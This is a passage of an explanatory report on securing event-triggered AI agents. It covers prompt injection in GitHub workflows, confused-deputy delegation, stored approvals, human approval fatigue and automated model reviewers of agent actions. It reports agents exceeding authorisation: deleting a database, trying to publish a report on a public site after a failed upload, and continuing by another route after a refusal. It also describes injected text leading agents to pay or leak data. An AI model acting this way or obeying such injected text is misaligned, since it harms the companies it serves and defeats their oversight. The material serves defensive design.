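| Nobody had reported it before | 343 |

The confirmed cases are 3.7% of the workflows scanned, but the rate varies widely between components. The most popular, Anthropic's claude-code-action, appeared in 5,212 workflows, with 13 confirmed cases. A simpler component, ai-inference, appeared in 795 workflows, with 393 confirmed cases. Anthropic's component has a built-in control over who can start it, which ai-inference lacks. This probably explains much of the gap, but people also use the two components for different jobs. A copied template may also have raised the count for ai-inference, since several of the affected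 files are named "summary.yml".

Most of the vulnerable workflows contained no agent, because ai-inference only returns text. The weakness was in the script that used this text as if it were safe. Prompt-to-script injection affected 419 of the 496 workflows, prompt-to-agent injection affected 103, and 26 had both. The vulnerable steps could change something on GitHub, such as a label or a comment, in 391 workflows, and could run commands or other tools in 307. A policy that covers only "AI agents" would miss most of these workflows.

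Many vulnerable workflows relied on a sentence in the prompt telling the model to ignore injected instructions. Wang and colleagues didn't count such sentences as a guard, because the same model reads both the warning and the attack.

"Confirmed" means that the researchers judged a workflow exploitable after reading it, not that anyone attacked it. They prioritized 187 of the 343 new cases for reporting, all in projects that had a star (GitHub's version of a bookmark) or at least one recorded successful run. The other 156 had neither, so many of those workflows may be abandoned or may never have worked. The researchers had received 26 responses from maintainers, who accepted or fixed 24 cases. The program also misses some vulnerabilities. The researchers checked 400 alerts that only other scanning tools had raised and found 13 real problems.

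### Incidents without a denominator

These incidents don't establish a failure rate for unattended AI, because incidents become public only when somebody notices them and decides to publish. The Philadelphia police learned of the false tip only because Anthropic told them, and PocketOS's trouble became known because its founder was angry enough to write about it. Mint reports that an expert cited by Reuters suspects leading AI companies have had other incidents that remain undetected or undisclosed. The incidents described here in most detail all involve Claude, but Anthropic published most of them itself, so they can't be used to rank Claude against other models.

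Calculating a failure rate also requires a count of all runs, including those where nothing went wrong. Anthropic's first search comes closest to providing such a rate, with three incidents in 141,006 runs, or about one in 47,000. But the runs were hacking tests with the usual safeguards off, the incidents came from one partner's evaluations, and the search missed a fourth incident, so the figure can't be applied to an agent that pays invoices.

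There is no reliable public figure for how many AI runs start without a person. The 13,392 workflows found on GitHub show that automated use of AI is common in software development, but the scan counted workflow files, which may have run thousands of times or never. People can also start GitHub workflows by hand. The scan also leaves out the mailboxes and accounting systems where other companies' agents work. Vendors whose servers start the runs could count them by trigger.

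## Whose authority does an automatic action carry?

When the coding agent deleted PocketOS's database, Railway's software could check the agent's token, but not whether anyone at PocketOS wanted the deletion. Every request an agent sends to another system relies on the authority of a person, organisation or service, called the principal. Authority here means the resources the principal may reach and the effects it may produce. The principal is easy to identify when an employee clicks "pay". It is harder to identify when a stranger's email starts the invoice agent at two in the morning, because the stranger sets off the run but the power to pay comes from someone inside the company, who is probably not watching.

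### Three ways to give an agent access

Suppose the email leads the invoice agent to try to change a supplier's bank details. What happens next depends on how the company gave the agent access.

| Arrangement | What the agent could reach | What the log would show |
|---|---|---|
| It borrows the finance manager's login | Everything she can open, including payroll and payment approvals | 02:14, finance manager: changed bank details, supplier 212 |
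| It uses a shared service account | Everything that any program on the account needs | 02:14, finance-service: changed bank details, supplier 212 |
| It has its own identity and delegated rights | The invoice mailbox, supplier look-ups and draft payments | 02:14, invoice agent for finance manager: change refused, supplier 212 |

Borrowing a login is the quickest option to set up, and it has become common, according to *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 blog post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. The agent may have the manager's password or run on her computer under her account. Either way, nobody can later tell her actions from the agent's. Financial systems often need non-repudiation, which means people cannot credibly deny transactions they made. Here the manager could truthfully deny making the change, but the log would attribute it to her.

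A service account belongs to a program or department instead of a person. If a payroll export, a nightly backup and the invoice agent share one, it needs enough access for all three, and the log does not show which of them acted. Programs often log in to such accounts with a fixed key. NIST warns that these keys don't prove identity, so anyone who finds one can use it, and that people often leave them unprotected in configuration files and logs.

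A service account may have more rights than the person using the agent. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) gives the example of an employee who asks an agent for everyone's salaries. The employee has no access to the personnel database, but the agent has access for administrative work and gives the employee the salaries.

NIST recommends the third arrangement, in which the agent has its own identifier, credentials and rights, and the company ties these to the person or system that operates it. AWS's *Agent identity and permission management* distinguishes agents that act on a user's request from agents that a trigger starts. When an agent acts for a user, that user's permissions limit it. The invoice agent has no such user at 02:14, so its limits have to come from permissions that somebody granted earlier.

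### The compiler that overwrote the bills

An agent with its own identity can still use its power for the wrong person. Norm Hardy's 1988 paper *The Confused Deputy* is the classic account of this problem. It tells a "nearly true story" from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers.

Tymshare's customers could run a compiler, which translates source code into machine instructions, and name a file to receive its debugging notes. The compiler also kept statistics on how people used the programming language. To let it save these statistics, the engineers gave it permission to write to files in its own directory, which also held the billing records. One customer named the billing file as the place for the debugging notes. The operating system found that the compiler had permission to write to that file and let it overwrite the bills.

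The obvious fixes don't work well. The compiler could refuse to write debugging notes anywhere in that directory, but some users might have legitimate access to files there. It could refuse the billing file by name, but other files were sensitive too, and someone would have to update the compiler whenever a new one appeared. Each exception complicated the rules, and the last time Hardy wrote down the conditions for opening a file, they needed fourteen "ands" and "ors".

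Hardy argues that the problem arose because the compiler had authority from two sources, its own permission and the customer's, and could not specify which one it was using. His remedy is a capability, a reference that both identifies a file and authorises its holder to use it. The customer would give the compiler a capability for the debugging file, but would have none for the billing file and so could not direct the compiler to that file.

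### When a stranger can start the run

Hardy's customer had an account with Tymshare, but anyone who knows the invoice agent's email address can start it. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes a similar case. A user authorises an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox, and one message contains text asking for a payment. The agent passes this request to a second agent that handles finance, but doesn't pass on its own restriction to read-only access. The payment service receives a valid credential and pays. It can confirm which agent called, but not that text in an email caused the call.

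Event triggers also make a confused deputy harder to define. According to *Proof-of-Continuity* (2026), one exists when a user lacks a privilege, the deputy has it, the user sends the deputy a request, and the deputy uses the privilege as a result. An honest supplier has no power to make payments from the company's account, but can send an invoice that the agent then pays. This meets all four conditions, even though it is exactly what the company wants. Comparing the sender's rights with the agent's cannot separate fraud from ordinary business. Giving the agent only the sender's permissions would solve the salary case but not this one, because a supplier has none.

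The company has to decide beforehand what an outsider's email may cause the agent to do. Following Hardy's idea of capabilities, it could give the agent the power to pay supplier 212 at the account on file, and no general power to pay. An email could then supply an invoice number and an amount. The agent would have no authority to pay a new bank account named in the email, though it might still pay supplier 212 too much.

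### Delegation step by step

Companies can build limits like these with tokens. Much current practice uses OAuth 2.0, a standard that lets one program act for a user without learning the user's password. For the invoice agent, delegation could work like this:

1. The company registers the agent under its own identity and records an owner.
2. The finance manager grants it part of her authority: reading the invoice mailbox, looking up suppliers and preparing payments of up to £5,000.
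3. When an email starts a run, a company server issues a token that names the manager as principal and the agent as the one acting. The token lists the permitted operations, works only with the mailbox and the accounting system, and expires after ten minutes.
4. The agent presents the token with each tool call. The receiving system checks that the token is genuine and current and that it covers the operation.
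5. If the agent passes work to a second agent, it exchanges its token for a narrower one. An agent that only checks suppliers' addresses gets permission to look up suppliers and cannot prepare a payment.

Researchers call this last step attenuation. The manager can give the invoice agent only authority the manager has, and the invoice agent can give the second agent only authority it received from the manager. Attenuation would have stopped the payment in *Authorization Architectures*, because the finance agent would have received a read-only token. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) also requires every link in the chain to be cryptographically traceable to a human grant.

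Anyone who steals an ordinary token can use it. NIST points to extensions that also make the sender prove that it holds a matching secret key. This stops many thieves from using a stolen token, but it does not help when the rightful holder uses the token for the wrong purpose.

Ibrahim and Li (2026), in *Overlaying Governance*, identify other weaknesses. A token's contents stay fixed after a server issues it, an agent may need an action that nobody listed, and long chains require tokens nested inside tokens. They propose treating delegation more like a contract, with conditions that the system checks at every request. For example, an agent might be allowed to read an employee's email only while inside the company's network. They support the design with formal proofs and speed tests on synthetic data, which don't show how well a real company would write the conditions.

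### What NIST has produced so far

In February 2026, NIST's concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) proposed a project to apply existing identity standards to agents. Much of the paper consists of open questions, including how to give an agent the least access it needs when nobody can fully predict what it will do, how to handle delegation on a user's behalf, and how to trace an action back to a person's authorisation. The project covers agents inside an organisation and leaves outside agents from untrusted sources for later.

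On 15 September NIST finalised its guidelines on protecting tokens from misuse. In October it published ten principles in Booth and colleagues' *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*. More than 600 responses to a concept paper shaped the principles, according to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*. Under the principles, each agent should have an identity traceable to whoever launched it, access that is minimal, temporary and revocable, and a log it cannot alter. The principles also separate what an agent may do from what it decides to try. Biometric Update reports that NIST says stopping a confused deputy takes several of these principles together, and acknowledges that current standards and technology do not fully meet all ten.

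By November, NIST had posted a summary of the comments on the page for its project, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, and was inviting more on a rolling basis. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the US government's new term for AI.) NIST plans to conclude the project with a practice guide that includes example systems built in its laboratory. For now, organisations have principles and component standards to follow, but no complete NIST design to copy.

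### Approvals that outlive their reasons

Short-lived tokens solve only part of the problem of time. In step 3 above, the server issues a ten-minute token in the middle of the night because of a grant the finance manager once made, and that grant may last for years.

*When Consent Outlives Context* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined what happens to an approval in eight widely available coding agents after the task that prompted it. Four of them (Codex, Gemini CLI, Goose and OpenCode) can store an approval as a rule that later tasks reuse. OpenCode's rule covers the exact command, while Goose's covers the whole tool.

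The researchers then measured how many actions that normally require approval would go through without it after a history of harmless tasks. Under Goose's rules, all of them did after one task. Under Gemini CLI's rules, 12% did after one task and 84% after 64. For Codex and OpenCode, the shares were about 12% and 11% after 64 tasks.

To find out what an attacker could gain, Zhang and colleagues ran 508 prompt-injection cases on six models with a simulated approval system. An attack succeeds if the model attempts the harmful action, a stored approval lets it through, and the action achieves its aim, so the success rate is the product of these three probabilities. For Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite after 64 harmless tasks, it was 0.476 × 0.995 × 0.741, or about 35%. With no stored approvals, the same model attempted the harmful action more often, in 90% of cases, but every attempt triggered an approval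 request and no attack succeeded. Stored approvals let attacks succeed by removing that request, not by making the model more willing to cause harm. The choice of model also matters, since Claude Sonnet 5 almost never attempted the harmful action and no attack on it succeeded.

The researchers also tested three of the real products, Codex, Gemini CLI and Goose, on 55 cases. Stored approvals raised the attack success rate by an average of 24.9 percentage points. The approved command stayed the same, but something it depended on had changed, such as the contents of a file. Kochar and colleagues' versioned consent record would not detect this change, because the tool's category stays the same. The researchers chose harmless tasks that would produce the approvals each attack needed, so the result shows what a patient attacker could achieve, not how often such attacks happen.

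None of these tests used scheduled agents, but Zhang and colleagues consider the problem particularly acute for these agents, which rely on stored approvals because no user is present. Narrower approvals reduced the risk in the simulated system. For the four models most affected, attacks succeeded 11–35% of the time when an approval covered a whole tool and 1–4% when it covered one exact resource. Tying each approval to its task reduced the success rate to zero, but it also meant that a later task needing the same action required a new approval. If each of the company's 200 daily invoices counts as a task, the finance manager would face at least 200 requests a day, and the agent would no longer run unattended.

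### Checking again just before the effect

Another remedy keeps earlier approvals but checks them again just before the action runs. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) collects 17 published security advisories about three agent products. In 12, the approval had never covered what the product went on to do. In one of these, the user approved a command without seeing all of its arguments. In the other five, something changed after the approval; for instance, someone rewrote an approved script. Thirteen of the 17 advisories concern one product, OpenClaw, so the collection is weak evidence of how common such faults are.

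Under his proposal, commit-time authorization, the system that makes a change checks the authority for it in the same indivisible step. Before a payment, it would confirm that:

- the approval is still in force;
- the facts behind the approval have not changed;
- any earlier steps are complete;
- the payee and amount are exactly those approved;
- nobody has cancelled the run.

The same approval has to pass every test. Suppose one manager approves a payment while the supplier's record is at version 7. The supplier's bank details then change, which makes the record version 8. A second manager approves the payment with the new details but later withdraws that approval. If the system checks separately for a live approval and for an approval of version 8, the first manager's approval will pass one check and the second manager's will pass the other, and the system will pay into an account that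 nobody currently approves.

Santos-Grueiro also tested whether models detect such changes themselves. The models were instructed to make a change only while its approval and the conditions behind it still held, and partway through the task either the approval or a condition lapsed. Without notice of the lapse, GPT-5.6 Sol completed the task without authority in 25 of 36 runs, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 30. With notice, those figures fell to one and zero. Two smaller models improved less, with 10 and 15 unauthorised completions despite the notice. Notifying the agent is therefore worthwhile, but an approval can lapse after the agent last checks it, and then only the receiving system can stop the action. The protected systems allowed no unauthorised changes, which is expected because the test scored them by the same rule they enforced.

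Santos-Grueiro's monitor added less than a millisecond on average to a process that took about 50 milliseconds, but refused work can cause longer delays. When sixteen workers tried to change the same record at once, only one succeeded, because its change made the other fifteen approvals out of date. In another test, even a change to a field the agent had never read voided an approval. If that happened to the payment overnight, when nobody can approve it again, it would have to wait until morning.

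The method assumes that every change passes through the checking system, that the services issuing approvals are trustworthy, and that the policy lists every relevant fact. Railway's 48-hour delay did not meet the first assumption because it covered the dashboard but not the API. When separate systems handle approval and payment, a payment can also go through after someone withdraws the approval. In Santos-Grueiro's design, the approval service issues a single-use reservation for the exact payment, and withdrawing the approval does not cancel the reservation before it expires. A shorter expiry reduces this risk but makes more legitimate payments fail.

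*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) goes further and proposes recalculating how much authority the agent should have. Its main example is a trading agent that passed its tests under certain market conditions. If the market becomes much more volatile, those tests no longer justify the same freedom, even though the agent and its credentials are unchanged. The system might then lower the agent's trading limit or require a person's approval. Each change in authority increases a version number. If the system authorises an order under version 41 and the limit falls while the order is queued, the version becomes 42 and the order must be authorised again.

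A company would have to record which evidence supports each permission and which conditions that evidence depends on. The method also works only if the system observes the relevant change. For example, the system would miss a supplier's bankruptcy if nobody had connected it to a source of such news. Shajari tested one prototype, with a simulated broker, and does not claim that the results extend to other fields.

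Rechecking authority is harder when agents delegate to each other. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that withdrawing a permission must interrupt agents mid-task, and warns that delegates can keep running after their supervising agent has stopped.

### A valid credential for the wrong payment

Suppose the company adopts all of these measures, and a regular supplier sends an invoice for £4,000 of goods that never arrived. The invoice agent prepares a payment to the account on file. The agent's token is genuine, the amount is within the limit, the finance manager's grant is still in force and no record has changed. *Delegation Without Trust* describes the general case, in which an agent has authority but uses it in a way nobody intended.

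The log entry for the false invoice would correctly show the agent, the manager and the grant, but not whether the manager is legally responsible. It would look the same as the entry for a genuine invoice. Enterprise Security Tech, summarising recent security guidance, warns that a compromised agent with excessive permissions can approve payments and still look legitimate in audit logs. To catch the false invoice, the company needs a rule about the payment itself, such as requiring each invoice to be compared with a delivery record.

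## Can a person or a second model approve each action?

A finance manager asked to approve the payment for goods that never arrived might remember that the delivery was late and refuse. But a busy manager may not read the request properly. Most of the evidence on how people handle such requests comes from coding agents, which have long asked their users for permission before running commands.

### People click yes

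Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of those prompts probably concern harmless commands, so the figure alone doesn't prove carelessness. But the same users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents before it starts work.

People who answer many requests tend to stop reading them, which researchers call approval fatigue. Some users then turn the requests off. According to Anthropic, 62% of Claude Code users have at some point switched off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents damaging files and finds that weak user review contributed to the damage in 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had let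 the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. Some reports involved both problems.

Software that infers users' preferences from past approvals can therefore get them wrong. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that users may approve repeatedly because they are tired or facing deadlines, and that vendors shouldn't assume they want the same decision automated in future.

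Approval fatigue also undermines company policy. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) points out that if approvals are a formality, the agent has more autonomy in practice than the policy states. It recommends measuring how long reviewers take and how often they edit or reject proposals. To test whether reviewers notice serious mistakes, it also suggests planting proposals that contain them and having the system block those proposals before they take effect.

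### One dangerous command among many

In one such test, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a purpose-built test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour was being studied. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Nothing dangerous ran, even if the tester approved the command.

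The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Anthropic's automated reviewer, a second model that checks actions before they run, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%, including 800 that a tester had approved. Requiring approval from both the tester and the model would have blocked 943 commands, only six more than the model alone, and allowed the other 110.

The share of dangerous commands that testers blocked also fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the model's rate stayed flat.

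The vendor ran this study and published it to support a change to its own product. The testers had no code or customers of their own at stake, and some may have assumed that nothing in a test environment could do real damage. A developer connected to a live database might read more carefully. Each tester saw only one planted command, so the fall from 17% to 5% compares different people, and those who got through 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest. Still, the gap between 13.6% and 89% is too large for these problems to explain easily.

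Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with automated review. This is weaker evidence because a model graded the harm and users chose their own mode, and people who prefer manual approval may do riskier work.

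### What better prompts can do

People judge an agent's actions better when they understand what they are being asked to approve. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond its instructions, such as reading bank transactions or buying an airport lounge pass. Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of this overreach. They did far better than Anthropic's testers, but they answered only 18 prompts, each in plain language and about familiar things.

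In another group, a model reviewed each action first and sent doubtful ones to the participant. It sent on all seven overreaching actions, but participants blocked them only 53.9% of the time. A model that refers hard cases to a person therefore still depends on that person to judge them correctly.

Most approval prompts in commercial products show a raw command on a single line, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026). Even a clear description of the next step can leave out the important fact. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example close to the invoice agent. A user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the outside auditor only summary totals. Text hidden in a supplier's note leads the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv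 and then ask to send that file to the auditor. Nothing in the request looks wrong, because the recipient is approved, the file name is ordinary, and the problem arose several steps earlier.

The researchers gave 80 volunteers one of four displays and 12 requests each, half of them unsafe.

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 16.3 seconds |
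| The exact details of the tool call | 43.3% | 23.4 seconds |
| Those details, the user's original instruction and a full log | 32.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, with a sentence stating the combined effect | 24.2% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from showing more information. The extra benefit of stating the combined effect is uncertain, since the 95% interval runs from about 20 percentage points fewer unsafe approvals to 4 points more. When a violation depended on a chain of several steps, the last two displays did equally badly, with seven unsafe approvals out of 30. Stating the combined effect also relies on software that traces where each file's contents came from, and in a separate test that software missed about 11% of violations.

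Good review also takes time. At 33 seconds each, approving the payments for the 200 daily invoices would take the finance manager nearly two hours, and some of those invoices arrive at two in the morning.

### How a model reviews actions

Claude Code's "auto mode" replaces most permission prompts with the automated reviewer. Anthropic made it the default for new sessions on several paid plans in August 2026, and Anthropic's current documentation, *permission modes*, lists it as the default for interactive sessions on every plan. Claude Code can generally read files and edit ordinary files in the project folder without going through the reviewer. Most other actions, including shell commands and web requests, go to the reviewer unless a fixed rule already allows or forbids them.

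According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, from March 2026, the reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the output of its tools. This stops the agent from talking the reviewer into a bad decision, and it keeps the reviewer from reading text that a stranger put in a file or web page. A separate program scans tool outputs for planted instructions and warns the agent about them.

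The disadvantage is that the reviewer can't always check where a detail came from. If an agent tries to cancel a job whose number the user never mentioned, the reviewer can't tell whether the agent looked the number up or invented it. A reviewer built this way for the invoice agent would see which bank account was being paid, but not whether the account number came from the supplier's record or from last night's email.

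The review has two stages. A fast first check gives a single yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it blocks, the model examines the action again, this time reasoning in writing before it decides. Anthropic reported these error rates in March:

| Stage | Safe calls blocked (10,000 real calls) | Overeager actions missed (52 real cases) | Data leaks missed (1,000 synthetic cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
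| First check only | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

An action is overeager when the agent is trying to help but goes beyond what the user authorised. The 17% figure comes from about nine misses in 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented to it. For example, it treated a request to "clean up" a proposed code change as permission to overwrite the project's history. This weakness could matter more in an unattended run, where the only instruction may be a prompt saved months ago.

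The August update added two outside tests. Apollo Research, a safety company, attacked the reviewer with synthetic cases, and the reviewer's miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. Trajectory Labs ran 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times against each of three Claude models in auto mode, and no attack succeeded. But even with permission checks off, attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time in the same evaluation. That left the reviewer almost nothing to stop, so the result is better evidence about the models than about the reviewer.

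*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports an independent stress test on deliberately ambiguous tasks. The test found a much higher miss rate, which the paper attributes to the different workload.

Anthropic designed the reviewer never to approve some actions, such as sending code or secrets to an outside destination. To take one of these actions, a user has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves. Organisations can add their own prohibitions. These prohibitions only work if the reviewer recognises the action, whereas a fixed rule on tool calls doesn't depend on a model's judgement.

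When the reviewer blocks something, the agent learns why and usually tries another approach. At Anthropic, Claude once failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. The reviewer blocked this and asked the user what to do. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and goes back to asking the user for approval. In March, a run with no person present ended at that point. According to the current documentation, Claude now keeps working without running the blocked action.

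OpenAI's Codex has a similar reviewer, placed at the boundary of a sandbox, the restricted area of the computer where the agent works. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes this reviewer as a second agent that reviews requests to act outside the sandbox. In its illustration, 9,280 of 10,000 actions stay inside the sandbox, and the reviewer approves 713 of the other 720 and denies seven. After four denials the agent finds a safer route, and after the other three it stops and asks the user. The reviewer caught 90.3% of synthetic overeager actions. However, it checks only requests to cross a boundary, according to OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation, so it would not see an agent delete the wrong file inside the sandbox.

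### Ten harmful calls in 10,000

Low error rates can still produce mostly false alarms when harm is rare. Suppose an agent makes 10,000 tool calls, of which 10 are harmful, and the reviewer has Anthropic's March error rates:

- It blocks about 40 of the 9,990 safe calls (9,990 × 0.4%).
- It catches about 8 of the 10 harmful calls (10 × 83%).
- It misses about 2 (10 × 17%).

Only about one in six blocked calls is harmful, so a person who checks them will see mostly harmless ones and may start approving them out of habit. The stricter first stage alone would miss fewer than one harmful call on average, but would block about 850 safe ones.

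If each invoice needs five reviewed calls, the hypothetical company would make 10,000 calls in ten working days. The reviewer would block about four safe calls a day and miss a harmful one nearly every week. The number of harmful calls is assumed, and error rates measured on coding tasks may not hold for accounting.

The arithmetic also treats each call as a separate event, which is unrealistic when someone is attacking the system. A fraudster whose email gets past the reviewer can send a similar one tomorrow, and agents try again after a block. If three different harmful attempts each had an independent 17% chance of getting through, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 1 − 0.83³, or about 43%. The real figure may be lower because similar attempts often get the same verdict, but the added risk is a good reason to limit repeated tries.

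### Approving a plan or a range of actions

*How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) surveyed 21 permission systems, nearly all from research papers, and tested five commercial agents from Anthropic and OpenAI. The commercial agents tended either to prompt users frequently or to rely on a model reviewer that users could barely see or control. Anthropic's Claude chatbot, for example, created an email draft without asking, even though the user had chosen "Needs approval" for that tool. The tests date from May and June 2026, so the products may have changed.

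The 21 systems had three main aims: little effort for the user, precisely defined rules, and enforcement that gives the same result every time. None fully achieved all three. Only six clearly let users change or withdraw a permission later, which is a serious gap for unattended agents with long-lasting permissions.

A person can approve a plan instead of each action. In Claude Code's plan mode, Claude studies the project and proposes changes, and it normally can't edit the project's files until the user accepts. The user can then approve each edit or leave the rest to the automated reviewer. The 39% rejection rate suggests that people read plans, but they may reject a plan because it is clumsy, so the figure doesn't show that they would notice a dangerous one.

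Approving plans also works poorly for event-triggered work. The invoice agent can't propose specific steps until an email arrives, and by then nobody may be there to read them. The finance manager could approve a general plan in advance, such as matching each invoice to a delivery record before preparing payment, but that plan wouldn't include the amount or bank account on tonight's invoice.

Another option is to approve a bounded range of actions. Li and colleagues built ConLeash, which describes each tool call by what it reads, where its output goes, how sensitive the data is and what it changes. A call inside a range the user has already approved runs without a prompt. Otherwise the system offers the user a choice of ranges, such as one file or a whole sales folder. For the invoice agent, one such range would be payments to supplier 212 at the account on file.

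Li and colleagues replayed 50 real coding sessions, in which 291 calls went beyond what the user had approved. ConLeash flagged 278 of them, and Auto mode flagged six. In one session, a user had approved work on one project and the agent deleted a folder in another. Auto mode allowed this because deleting a local file looked like routine work. It checks whether an action seems dangerous, not whether the user approved it, so Li and colleagues regard the two methods as complementary.

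ConLeash relies on a model to describe each call, which takes nearly five seconds, and a wrong description can lead to a wrong decision. It also can't express time limits such as "allow for today".

People seem willing to grant bounded permissions. In a test with 16 users, they chose "always allow" in 46.3% of decisions when the permission covered a limited range, and in 13.3% when it covered a whole tool. A third group in Yan's study set rules in advance for broad categories, such as spending money. They chose "ask me" for 114 of 140 rules, which postponed most of the decisions, and then blocked only about 40% of the overreach. People may find it easier to commit to a limit when they see a real case than when they consider a general category beforehand, though the two studies differ in many other ways.

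### Saving approval for what nobody can undo

A company could also let the agent make changes that are easy to reverse and ask a person only about the rest. The invoice agent could draft payments overnight, and a person would approve their release. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026) proposes holding reversible changes in a temporary buffer until the system commits or discards them, while irreversible actions such as sending an email go through a separate approval process. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) tests automated approvers in a similar set-up that rolls back a blocked command and tells the agent why it was blocked. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) states the general principle that actions deserve more independent review beforehand if they are harder to repair.

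It can be hard to judge whether an action is reversible. In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) sort agents' tools into five classes. They count a change as fully reversible only if the system saved the entire earlier state, the principal can restore it without anyone else's help, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. A payment fails the second condition because the recipient or the bank must return the money. Restoring an old copy of a file can also destroy a colleague's later work.

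Waghmare and Sufi drafted labels for 536 tools with the help of AI. When Sufi later reviewed 148 of them, again with AI help, he agreed with 75 and rated 67 as harder to undo than the draft had.

Their system also failed to reduce the number of approval prompts. When they replayed 1,209 harmless runs from existing benchmarks, it would have asked for approval 1,904 times, compared with 1,895 for a simple rule based on whether a tool reads or writes. It covered the harmful action in all 29 attacks they could trace, compared with 18 for the simple rule. However, all 11 extra cases came from treating web requests as a possible way to leak data, so they aren't evidence that better labels for reversibility catch more attacks.

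### Should a model's judgement replace a person's?

Anthropic argues for automated review by comparing it with what people actually do, and doesn't claim that a model is better than careful human review. In March, it wrote that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who checks every action properly, and in August it still advised users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

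Li and colleagues consider a model unsuitable as the only safeguard for critical actions, even if it performs well on average, because its verdicts can vary, are hard to audit and don't adapt well to what a particular user wants. When told of a conflict in which auto mode would approve an action and ConLeash would ask, all 16 participants in their study preferred ConLeash. But ConLeash's own designers ran the study, and the system people trust isn't always the one that works best.

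Simon Willison, an independent developer, comments on Anthropic's post *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* in a 2026 post of the same name. He accepts that automated review is better than asking people to click "OK" every few steps, but notes that the automated reviewer still let through 11% of the dangerous commands. He wants independent confirmation of the results on prompt injection, and would rather run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm.

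The tester study is good evidence against asking people about every command, but it doesn't show much about a finance manager who reviews three unusual payments a day with the delivery records open. In an unattended run, the alternative to a model reviewer is often no review at all, which makes 89% look much better. Willison's limits on access should still come first, so that an action the reviewer wrongly approves can't do much damage. Whether a model's approval satisfies a law that requires human involvement is a separate question.

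### When nobody answers

If an unattended run needs approval and nobody responds, the action should not go ahead. According to Anthropic's documentation, when Claude Code runs with no person present, by default it denies any call that needs approval unless a rule or program has approved it. It also denies the action if auto mode's reviewer returns no verdict, for example because the check timed out. Another mode refuses everything that would normally cause a prompt, so the run never waits for an answer.

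Codex stops after repeated denials, while Claude Code lets an unattended run continue. Continuing is useful if one doubtful invoice would otherwise hold up 199 others, but it also gives the agent a chance to get round the refusal. One person interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* refused several requests, watched the agent carry on by another route and couldn't tell whether it still respected the limit. A refusal should therefore cover the result as well as the particular call. If the invoice agent isn't allowed to pay a new bank account, it also shouldn't be able to add that account to the supplier's record and then pay it.

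If the agent found a doubtful invoice at 02:14, it could save the payment as a draft, record what it had checked, notify a named person and move on to the next invoice. It should not tell the supplier that the money is on its way. In the morning, the manager would see the invoice alongside the changed bank details and the missing delivery record. If she approved the payment, the system would check the facts again before paying. If nobody answered by a set date, the request would expire.

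Refusing an action can also do harm. A late payment may incur a fee, and a website may stay down all night because an agent couldn't get permission to restart a server. The company should decide in advance what the agent may do in such cases, such as letting it switch to a backup server but not delete anything. If urgent requests regularly go unanswered at night, the company needs someone on call, or it should give the agent a smaller job.

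## Can rules be attached to the action itself?

Once a company has decided what its invoice agent may do at night, it can write that decision as rules and have ordinary software apply them to every tool call. This is activity-based enforcement, in which rules allow, change or block an action according to what it does, what it acts on, and which actions came before it. The software applies a fixed rule to the same call in the same way every time, however many invoices it handles. But someone has to write the rules, and the software has to monitor every action that matters.

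### From proposed call to decision

The software that applies the rules is called a monitor, and it sits between the agent and its tools. A payment would pass through it like this:

1. The agent proposes a tool call named "prepare payment", with a supplier number, an amount and a bank account as its arguments.
2. The monitor intercepts the call before the accounting system receives it.
3. The monitor finds the rules for that tool and applies them to the principal behind the run, the operation, the arguments and the history of the run so far.
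4. The monitor allows the call, changes it, holds it for a person or blocks it.
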